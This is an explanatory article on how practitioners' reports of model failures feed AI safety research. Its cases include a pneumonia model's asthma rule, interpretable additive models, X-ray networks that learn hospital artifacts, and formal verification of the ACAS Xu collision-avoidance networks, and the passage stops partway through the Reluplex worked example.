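# Feedback loops between practitioners and researchers in AI safety

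## Users, method developers and the loop between them

AI safety is the field of research and engineering that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or behaviour their makers did not intend. Some of what the field knows about failure comes from people whose main job is something else. The feedback loop between practitioners and researchers starts when a hospital doctor, an aircraft engineer or a software team at a bank uses a model, finds that it fails in some way, and tells somebody. Sometimes researchers then turn the complaint into a general problem, develop a technique for it, and complete the loop by giving the technique to people who can try it.

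In AI safety, a practitioner is anyone who builds, deploys, tests or relies on an AI system as part of other work. Clinicians, for example, read a model's output alongside a patient's record and are responsible for the decision. Certification engineers must show regulators that an aircraft's software is safe enough to fly. Downstream developers build products on models that another company trained. Product safety teams watch for misuse and failure once a system is on the market, and outside testers probe models they did not help make. Some practitioners know machine learning well. Those whose expertise is instead in the field where the system is used, such as medicine, aviation or banking, are called domain users.

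Methods researchers mainly develop general techniques for training, testing, explaining or verifying models. They most need to hear about methodological gaps, meaning needs that arise in practice and that no existing technique meets.

### The five steps

To illustrate one full turn of the loop, suppose an emergency agency uses a model trained on earlier disasters to map damaged buildings from satellite images after earthquakes and floods.

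1. Using the system. The agency runs the model on a new disaster. It brings a real task, and the developers bring a model that works on the agency's own images and computers.
2. Noticing a failure. Someone at the agency sees that the map shows collapsed houses as intact. To see this, a person needs knowledge of the truth from another source, such as field visits or long experience. The developers, for their part, have to provide output that people can check, as physicians could when they caught a pneumonia model treating asthma as a sign of low risk.
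3. Restating the failure as a general problem. A complaint about one town becomes a question about distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets in use. The researcher knows which problems already have names and solutions. The agency knows which details of the case matter and which are accidents.
4. Developing a method. Most of the labour falls to the researcher, but the agency has to supply data, correct labels, and the limits of time and equipment within which an answer is any use to it.
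5. Trying the method in use. The agency gives up staff time and accepts some risk, and the researcher has to stay around long enough to hear how it went. The trial is itself a use, so whatever goes wrong in it starts the loop again.

The invented agency faces a real problem. *Mission Critical* (Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 study by Benson and Ecker in which the accuracy of damage-detection models fell by as much as 30% at a new disaster site.

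The loop can stop at any of these points. A practitioner with a deadline will often work around a failure, and then nobody outside the office hears about it.

### Sticky information and lead users

Research on industrial products helps explain why a practitioner can't just write a problem down, send it to a researcher and wait. Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to another place in a form that a particular recipient can use. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) lists several sources of this cost. Much expertise is tacit. Medical experts, for example, are generally unaware of the rules they follow in reaching a diagnosis, so they cannot write them out. The recipient may also lack the background to understand the information. And there may be too much to send, because nobody can tell beforehand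 which details will matter. Von Hippel cites a 1977 study by Teece of 26 international technology transfers, in which moving the know-how took between 2% and 59% of total project costs, and 19% on average.

In product development, users usually start out knowing the need, and manufacturers start out knowing the possible solutions. The user states a need, the developer builds a prototype, and the user tries it and discovers that the stated need was wrong or incomplete. Then they repeat the process. Tyre and von Hippel studied 27 field failures in machines that assembled circuit boards. The machines' designers worked two to three hours by car from the plant, and the problem-solving moved between laboratory and plant from zero to seven times per failure, about twice on average. No single fact that the engineers collected was very hard to transfer, but they could not have known which facts to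 ask for without doing diagnostic work at the plant. The alternative was to ship nearly the entire plant environment to the laboratory.

Developers and users can reduce the number of exchanges between them. Makers of custom chips used to pass prototypes back and forth with each customer. Later they put the constraints of their fabrication process into a design program and gave it to customers, who could then design and simulate circuits on their own. Von Hippel reasons that if a manufacturer's knowledge is needed in *n* customer projects and each customer's knowledge in only one, the manufacturer has *n* times as much incentive to make its knowledge easy to use as each customer has. But von Hippel (1998) also acknowledges at the outset of *Economics of Product Development by Users* that there is a reason to hand problems to specialists, because people who solve many problems of one type get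 better at it.

The arithmetic suggests that developers of widely used AI models should invest heavily in tools and guidance for practitioners, but they do so unevenly. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) had two raters score 89 geospatial foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large archives of satellite data that users adapt to tasks such as mapping forests. Nearly a third offered practitioners no support beyond the source code. One plausible reason is that a research group that gives its model away earns nothing from additional users, so it lacks the incentive von Hippel describes.

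Users also differ in how much they can teach. In earlier work, von Hippel argued that ordinary users are poor guides to new needs because their experience ties them to the products they already have. He proposed asking lead users instead. *Predicting the Source of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) defines these as users who face needs months or years before most of a market does, and who stand to benefit greatly from a solution. Lead users are also limited by their experience, but that experience already includes needs that others will face later.

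Von Hippel and Glen Urban tested the idea on software for designing printed circuit boards, where the trend was towards denser boards. They used survey answers to sort 136 users into 38 with the traits of lead users and 98 others. In the lead group 87% had built their own design system, against 1% of the rest, partly because the question about building one's own system helped to sort the respondents. The next stage provides better evidence. Experts from five lead-user firms specified an improved system, using only features that at least one of the firms already had running. Urban and von Hippel then described it to other users alongside three alternatives, at the same price as the other new concepts. Of those who answered, 78.6% put it first, against 4.9% for the best commercial product. However, only 71 of the 173 people who received the questionnaire returned a usable answer, and they were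 stating preferences rather than making purchases. Von Hippel adds that one should expect so much home-built technology only where users gain enough from it to justify the effort.

### Use as a source of understanding

An old view separates improving products from producing new knowledge. Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, set it out in his 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*. In his account, scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and the results then flow through applied research and development into technology. On this view, practitioners receive knowledge at the end of the process and have none to give back to researchers.

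In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes replaced Bush's single line from basic to applied research with two separate questions: whether the research seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use inspire it.

| | Use not a consideration | Use a consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
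| Does not seek it | Unnamed | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr worked on the structure of the atom with no application in view. In his mature years, all of Pasteur's studies were applied, to rabies or anthrax or spoiled milk, and they laid the foundations of microbiology. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, adds the case of Irving Langmuir, who became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric. No scientist had seen such surfaces before industry produced them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and the company got patents. The case is relevant here because the surfaces were products of technology, as AI models are.

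In Edison's case, the loop broke between noticing and restating. While heating a filament in a vacuum, he observed an odd electrical effect, wrote it in his notebook and went back to working on the light bulb. Stokes credits the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg with remarking that Edison might have shared the Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had pursued the implications.

*Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) points out that Stokes did not rank Pasteur's quadrant above the others, though people often cite him as if he had. A second, much less famous diagram in Stokes's book shows pure basic and pure applied work each continuing on its own path, with use-inspired research sometimes linking them and influence running both ways. Even the quadrant he left unnamed includes research, such as the systematic observation behind a field guide to birds. Stokes's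 scheme therefore shows that practical use can prompt fundamental work, but it doesn't show how often this happens or that every researcher should look for users.

### Methods-driven and application-driven research

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction within machine learning in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*. In methods-driven research, researchers design general methods and judge them by results on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. This approach favours very large datasets, a handful of measures such as accuracy, and techniques that are not tailored to any one problem. In application-driven research, they design and judge methods by the needs of a particular real-world problem. Rolnick and colleagues want both, though they think reviewers and hiring committees undervalue application-driven work.

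The difference between users and method developers is easiest to see in what they count as success. To a methods-driven researcher, labelling land cover in satellite images and identifying animals in photographs are both image classification, but the users in each case have different needs that an accuracy score doesn't measure. People who map land cover have to run the model over huge areas, often on modest computers, so it matters how much computation each prediction takes. Ecologists counting animals need to know how uncertain each identification is, because the counts go into further statistical models.

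Methods developed for one application can also help with others. Fourier Neural Operators, a technique for solving the equations of fluid flow, later proved useful for increasing the resolution of climate data and predicting the properties of materials.

The group's most striking example comes from remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellite and aerial images. They write that a simple random forest beats highly regarded vision models such as Vision Transformers on many problems in this field. A random forest trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. A Vision Transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. They say such results frequently shock researchers, who see the gap only when they engage with end users.

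This is thin evidence. The paper gives no figures for the comparison, and its only reference for it is the article that introduced Vision Transformers. Rolf and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the Rolnick paper, do give reasons to believe the claim. Vision researchers developed their networks on photographs with three colour channels, whereas the Sentinel-2 satellites record thirteen, so forcing satellite data into a model built for photographs discards most of the channels. The land cover at a point depends largely on the colours and textures right there, so a network gains little from taking in a wide scene; one specialised design reached the best results of its day at nearly a hundredth of the usual size. Labels are scarce because somebody often has to visit the place to collect them. At ten metres per pixel, the world's land comes to nearly 1.5 trillion pixels, which makes a model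 that needs little computation attractive.

"Only" is probably too strong, because any researcher could run a random forest on satellite data without speaking to a user. Users give researchers a reason to make the comparison and a better idea of what to measure.

The example is also dated. Researchers have since built transformers specifically for satellite data, although *The role of spatial context and multitask learning* (2026) still describes the random forest as one of the most established classifiers for mapping crops over large areas. In *Ecological mapping with geospatial foundation models* (2026), two of these transformers scored 0.74 and 0.75 at mapping the density of forest canopy, against 0.54 for ResNet, an older image network, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEarth model on US farming tasks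 against purpose-built models that use conventional satellite features. AlphaEarth was competitive at predicting crop yields when the training data were local, but transferred less well to new places. These results are roughly what one would expect if methods researchers had learned some of what satellite users were telling them.

### Gaps and bugs

Many failures in use need no research. A fault is an ordinary bug if known techniques could fix it, however much damage it does. Suppose a team tests its crop map on fields scattered at random among the training fields. Neighbouring fields resemble each other, so the test will overestimate the map's accuracy in regions without training data. The consequences could be serious, but the remedy is already known. The team can hold out whole regions for testing or leave a buffer between training and test areas.

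Suppose a ministry wants to know how accurate the map is in a country where nobody has collected ground truth. Rolf and colleagues note that collecting fresh labels for every new region and year is rarely if ever feasible, and that there has been little research on evaluating models without them. Because of this methodological gap, the ministry can describe exactly what it needs and still find no method that provides it.

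Sometimes a technique exists but the user has not heard of it. Young and colleagues surveyed eleven researchers at a conservation monitoring centre, a small group whose answers they treat as exploratory. Participants said their ideal tool would gather satellite and climate data for a list of places and prepare it for analysis. Geospatial foundation models already produce something close to this, compact numerical summaries of any location, and Young and colleagues read the request as a sign of poor communication. Another answer looks more like a request to change the methods themselves. Of the ten participants who said what would most help them trust a model's output, five chose a clear display of where the model is confident and where it is uncertain, and three chose high accuracy on benchmarks.

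These cases look much the same to a domain user, because in each the tool doesn't do what they need. Telling them apart takes someone who knows what methods already exist. If that person mistakes a bug for a gap, a researcher may spend months on a solved problem. The opposite mistake leads somebody to patch the gap locally, and the next user runs into it again.

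## Errors that domain experts see and test scores miss

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Doctors would admit patients at high risk of dying and send those at low risk home to recover. Recovering at home costs less and is also safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weakened immune systems. The researchers trained several kinds of model on past patients' records.

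*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much older method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

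### The asthma rule

The project was also testing a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. It learned the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, later described what happened. Nobody needed medical training to find the rule odd, as Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out, but the team did need doctors to explain it. At the next project meeting the doctors said that the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, so asthmatics with pneumonia had probably gone straight into hospital, or even into intensive care. Asthmatics also pay attention to their breathing and probably sought help sooner. They did so well under this fast, aggressive treatment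 that they died less often than other patients. (The 2015 paper states the part about intensive care as fact. In Caruana's later account it is the doctors' best explanation.)

So the prediction was right for asthmatics who get that care, but the project's goal was to use it to decide who gets care. A hospital using a model that ranked asthmatics as low-risk might send them home, and they would lose the treatment that had made them low-risk.

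The AUC could not expose this because the asthmatics in the records held back for testing had also received prompt treatment, so a model scored better if it ranked them as low-risk. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that an insurer setting money aside for future care would want a model that includes it, since the insurer only needs to predict who will survive under current care.

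The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, such as retraining it without asthmatics or removing asthma from the inputs. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned to rate them as low risk too. The team used logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

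The team inferred that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern because a less accurate method had, but nobody found the pattern inside a network. No patients were harmed, because the networks never reached a clinical trial. The case is good evidence that a model can score well and still make a dangerous prediction, but it doesn't show how often such predictions injure people.

The asthma error was an ordinary bug. The methodological gap was that no available model was as accurate as a neural network and also let a doctor check its contents.

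### Generalized additive models

Caruana and colleagues tried to fill the gap with generalized additive models, or GAMs, which statisticians had invented in the 1980s. A GAM gives each feature of the patient its own curve and adds up the results. The newer version also includes some pairs of features, and its name, GA2M, stands for a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

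- $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which here is the patient's probability of dying, $p$.
- $g$ is the link function, which converts that probability to a scale on which effects can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the log odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.
- $\beta_0$ is the baseline. In the pneumonia model it is about −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk.
- $f_j(x_j)$ is the contribution of a single feature, such as age. Logistic regression forces this to be a straight line, whereas in a GAM it can bend or jump.
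- $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ is the extra contribution of two features together. Cancer, for example, raises the risk most in the youngest patients. A heat map can display each of these terms.

The training algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks pairs of features by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best ones. The pneumonia model has 46 features and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so a doctor has 56 graphs to look at. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't change their average score.

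Caruana and colleagues used one of the original datasets, which had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died. They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC on pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost (a sequence of small models, each correcting the last) | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 |

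These differences are small. More importantly, making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this task. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from its curves. Doctors had divided age and other continuous measurements into bands for the logistic regression, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph. The graphs also showed two similar patterns that the 1990s project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each seemed to protect patients. They also revealed that the recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because the hospitals had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

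Health researchers still use the method. For example, *The world's oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* (2026) describes a prediction model for Aboriginal women's perinatal mental health built with a modern version of it, the Explainable Boosting Machine.

### Editing the asthma term

In this example of what an edit does, the baseline comes from the 2015 model, while the patient, the doctor's correction and the hospital's cut-off are imaginary. The asthma effect comes from *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), which estimated from 1989 hospital data that a history of asthma lowers the odds of dying from pneumonia by 20%.

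Take a 70-year-old with asthma. At 70 the age term is about zero, and suppose the patient's other terms also cancel out. A 20% cut in the odds changes the log odds by $\ln 0.8 = -0.223$, so the total score is $-2.197 - 0.223 = -2.420$. The model converts this back to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2.420}} \approx 0.082$$

Now suppose the hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 9%.

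| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned: −0.223 | −2.420 | 8.2% | Home |
| Removed: 0 | −2.197 | 10.0% | Hospital |
| Redrawn by a doctor: +0.4 | −1.797 | 14.2% | Hospital |

Nothing else in the model changes, and predictions for patients without asthma stay the same.

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool for editing a model on screen. A doctor reshapes a curve by dragging it, sees at once how the model's measured performance changes, and records the reason for the edit so that others can review or undo it. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician on the research team used the tool to edit a pneumonia model in which predicted risk fell for people over 100. Physicians feared that acting on this drop would deprive very old patients of care.

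They may well have been right. Caruana and colleagues had seen the same drop in 2015 and suspected an accident of the data, which contained very few patients over 95. But they also mentioned the possibility that people who live past 100 belong to a rare, genetically hardy group. An expert who smooths the curve assumes the first explanation and may be removing a real effect.

### What an edit cannot recover

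The +0.4 in the example is a guess, and any real correction would be too. Removing the term gives an asthmatic only the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, but the doctors believed that untreated asthmatics were at higher risk. If nearly all asthmatics received prompt treatment, nobody can tell from the records how much higher. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives the example of a hospital that gives a daily aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions. No model trained on that hospital's records can estimate what would happen without the aspirin.

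Deleting asthma from the records before training is no better. Patients with asthma share other features, such as wheezing, and a retrained model can attribute part of the pattern to those features, where it is harder to spot. Caruana advises keeping the variable in the data and editing its term in the model after training.

American guidelines prefer a simpler tool for deciding whether to admit a patient with pneumonia. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, they recommend the Pneumonia Severity Index, which sorts patients into five risk classes and suggests home treatment for the lowest two. The index counts heart failure, kidney disease and several other illnesses, but *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* does not list asthma among them. Doctors can check every item in the index, but they have to allow for asthma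 themselves.

Continuing to measure a model's accuracy once doctors are using it can also fail as a safeguard. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival and reserves the treatment for patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who would have benefited now go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted, so its AUC goes up.

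Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without any unusual assumptions about the treatment. In their simplified setting, a model predicts each patient's outcome from a single yes-or-no feature. Doctors used to treat everyone, and now treat only patients with a good predicted outcome. If the treatment helps both groups, the new policy harms the group that loses it, and the AUC never falls. A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nobody's outcome, so it was useless for making decisions.

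The pneumonia networks would probably have behaved differently. If asthmatics had gone home and died, the deaths would have been among patients ranked as safe, so the AUC would have dropped, revealing the mistake only after patients had died. A change in AUC therefore means little unless one knows whom doctors treated before the model was introduced. A trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the model is more informative.

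### Can doctors read the graphs?

The case for GAMs depends on experts reading them correctly. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested this with twelve doctors at a German university hospital. They trained a GA2M on American intensive-care records to predict death in hospital, then picked eight of its graphs, four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it. After a ten-minute instruction video, each doctor read values off the graphs, judged 30 yes-or-no statements about them, said how certain they felt, and decided whether each graph belonged in the final model.

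The doctors were new to the method but could mostly follow it. They judged 83% of the statements correctly, where guessing would have got about half. Specialists did best at 89% and residents worst at 78%. When asked how certain they were, the doctors' median answer was "Certain", and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand the graphs.

The doctors hardly agreed at all on which graphs to keep, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement because the question left a lot of room for interpretation. Some doctors kept most graphs and planned to treat the output with caution, while others kept only those that matched what they knew. The study used only twelve volunteers and a home-made questionnaire, so it isn't conclusive. Still, the result is a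 problem for any procedure that relies on an expert to remove the bad terms, because a different expert might well remove different ones.

Making the model readable also reduced its performance. A GA2M that used all 714 available features reached an AUC of 0.872. To get a model that doctors could review in reasonable time, the team cut the features to 34 and limited the number of feature pairs, and the AUC fell to 0.850. Some graphs were still hard to judge separately because the model included both a total score for a patient's level of consciousness and the scores that make up that total, so a reader would have to consider several graphs together.

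Reviewing a model this way is a job for the people who prepare it. Caruana says in the interview that many end users never want to look at the model and would rather have something like a traffic light. If the reviewers miss an error, a clinician using the model is unlikely to find it.

### From suspicious curves to questions about treatment

The asthma pattern is a defect when the model is used to decide admissions, but it is also evidence that a treatment works, which makes it useful to someone studying medical care. Lengerich and colleagues use GAMs to study care in this way. They look for places where the risk of death changes in a way that biology alone would not explain, and ask whether doctors' habits are responsible.

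Lengerich and colleagues' method searches each curve for sudden jumps and for reversals, where risk falls although the patient's condition is getting worse. It detects a jump by checking whether a step fits the observed deaths better than a sloping line. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, and the team found in simulations that such thresholds can produce both jumps and reversals.

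In the 1989 pneumonia data, the risk of death rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. Chronic conditions again seem protective. Patients with a history of chest pain had more than 30% lower odds of death, and those with chronic lung disease had 18% lower odds. Lengerich and colleagues then studied about three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital system. Patients with a severe excess of sodium in the blood, above 155 units, were less likely to die than patients at 145, the edge of the healthy range. Doctors also use more fluids and electrolytes to correct the problem from around 150. Similarly, risk peaks at a moderately high level of creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, then falls at higher levels, where doctors use continuous dialysis more.

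Lengerich and colleagues suggest that moderately ill patients would benefit from treatment that now goes mainly to the sickest. This is worth investigating, but hospital records alone can't establish it, because people with very high creatinine may differ in other ways. Some, for instance, may have been on dialysis for years and be in hospital for something less deadly. Sharp rises in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have faded from the more recent records, which is what one would expect if doctors had come to rely less on round numbers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the explanation either.

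### Pneumonia detectors and hospital fingerprints

In the pneumonia records, asthma was a named column, so a doctor could question it. An X-ray has only pixels, and a network can learn patterns in them that nobody has named.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A standard image network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

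In the training data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH. After outside reviewers had seen the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a check that ignored the images and ranked each patient by the pneumonia rate of their hospital. This alone gave an AUC of 0.861. AUC measures how often a sick patient is ranked above a healthy one, and in many of these pairs the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so ranking by hospital put them in the right order. Within a single hospital, this method gives every patient the same rank, and there the trained network scored much lower, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

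Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right were particularly useful, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether pneumonia detectors exploit this, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

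| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, so that knowing the hospital didn't help predict it, the network did equally well there and in Indiana. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew, the network scored better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because the patients came from the same hospitals each time and only the pneumonia rates differed.

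The network evidently used signs of illness as well as signs of which hospital an image came from. It scored above 0.8 both within Mount Sinai and in Indiana, where a network that recognised only hospitals would have scored about 0.5. People now sometimes overstate the study's findings. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), for example, says the networks were identifying the hospital and not the disease. The Indiana figures are also imprecise, since only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia. Performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons. Some of the gap in pneumonia rates may come from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

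The problem remains even when researchers train and test a network at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

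Tests on data from other hospitals can catch a network that relies on one hospital's tokens or scanners, but not one that relies on a shortcut that works everywhere. Benchmarks for distribution shift have since made such tests routine in some fields. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that has learned to look for tubes could score well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been given a tube yet.

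## Turning a user's safety requirement into a research problem

The hospital researchers found a problem in a model that was already trained. Aviation engineers usually know before a system's first flight what it must never do, and they have to convince a regulator that it won't do it. In 2017, one such requirement led to a new method of formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range.

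### ACAS Xu

Large commercial aircraft must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing a family of successors called ACAS X. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, issues turning instructions.

Engineers compute the instructions in advance. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to different next states with known probabilities. They penalise near-collisions heavily and unnecessary alerts lightly. An algorithm then calculates a score for every possible instruction in every situation and stores it in a table.

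For ACAS Xu the table took up more than 2 GB, and engineers worried that certified aircraft hardware would not have the memory for it. Kyle Julian, Mykel Kochenderfer and others therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table. They later replaced it with an array of 45 small networks that needs less than 3 MB. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe these networks. Each has five inputs:

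- the distance to the other aircraft, or intruder ($\rho$)
- the direction of the intruder, relative to one's own heading ($\theta$)
- the intruder's heading, relative to one's own ($\psi$)
- one's own speed ($v_{\text{own}}$)
- the intruder's speed ($v_{\text{int}}$)

Two more variables determine which network the system uses: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the designers chose nine values, and which of the five advisories the system gave last. This makes 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units in six layers. Each network scores all five advisories, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5° per second and a strong one is 3° per second.

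Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. That is not enough for a network, because it also produces an answer at every point between the simulated ones, and any of those answers could be wrong. The dedicated verification tools of the time could not check those answers either, because they could handle only very small networks, for example 10 to 20 hidden units in a single layer.

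Julian and Kochenderfer wrote *Reluplex* with Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill, who work on automated reasoning. Because the team included the people who built the networks, it probably avoided many of the exchanges that von Hippel observed between designers and plants.

### An expectation written as a formula

Any pilot would agree that if another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer, the system should not report that the way is clear. Katz and colleagues wrote this as property 3 of ten. It applies to inputs in the following range, with distance in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

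$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$

For all such inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. To check this, a verifier searches for an exception, meaning an input in the range for which

$$y_{\text{clear}} \le y_i \quad \text{for each of the other four advisories } i.$$

If the verifier finds an input that violates the property, the engineers get a concrete encounter to examine. If it proves that there is no such input, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

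Somebody had to define "straight ahead" as within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) on either side. The team also exempted the three networks used when an aircraft's last advisory was "clear of conflict" and it has at least 60 seconds until it loses vertical separation, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be a reasonable answer there. These choices depend on knowing how the system is meant to behave, and a verifier cannot check them.

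### How Reluplex searches

Each hidden unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer. If the total is positive, the unit passes it on unchanged, and if not, it passes on zero. This is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

If we knew which units were on (passing a value) and which were off (passing zero), the network would reduce to a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could then settle the question quickly. Trying both cases for every unit is impractical, because 300 units have $2^{300}$ combinations of on and off, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can take a very long time in the worst case.

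Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", puts off the choice between on and off for as long as it can:

1. Give each hidden unit two variables, $b$ for its total before the ReLU and $f$ for the value it passes on. Write the weights as linear equations and the sought-after violation as limits on the inputs and outputs.
2. Set all the variables to zero, even if this breaks some of the limits.
3. Use simplex steps to bring variables back within their limits.
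4. Find a unit where $f$ does not equal $\max(0, b)$ and change one of the two to match the other. If this pushes something else out of its limits, return to step 3.
5. If the same unit has needed five such repairs, split the problem in two, with $b \ge 0$ in one branch and $b \le 0$ in the other.
6. Stop with a counterexample once everything fits, or with a proof once every branch has ended in a contradiction.

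The program also keeps narrowing the range of values each variable could take. If the limits already force $b$ to be positive, the unit must be on, so the program doesn't need to split it. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the units, the narrowed ranges determined whether the others were on or off.

The team compared Reluplex with existing general-purpose solvers by running each program on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Of the existing solvers, two solved none, two solved two each, and the commercial solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

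### A two-unit example

The following network comes from Katz and colleagues. It has one input $x$, two hidden units and one output $y$:

$$b_1 = x, \qquad b_2 = -x, \qquad y = f_1 + f_2$$

The output $y$ is the absolute value of $x$. Suppose an engineer requires $y$ to stay below 0.5 whenever $x$ is between 0 and 1. The algorithm looks for a violation, meaning a case where $0 \le x \le 1$ and $y \ge 0.5$.

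| Change made | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
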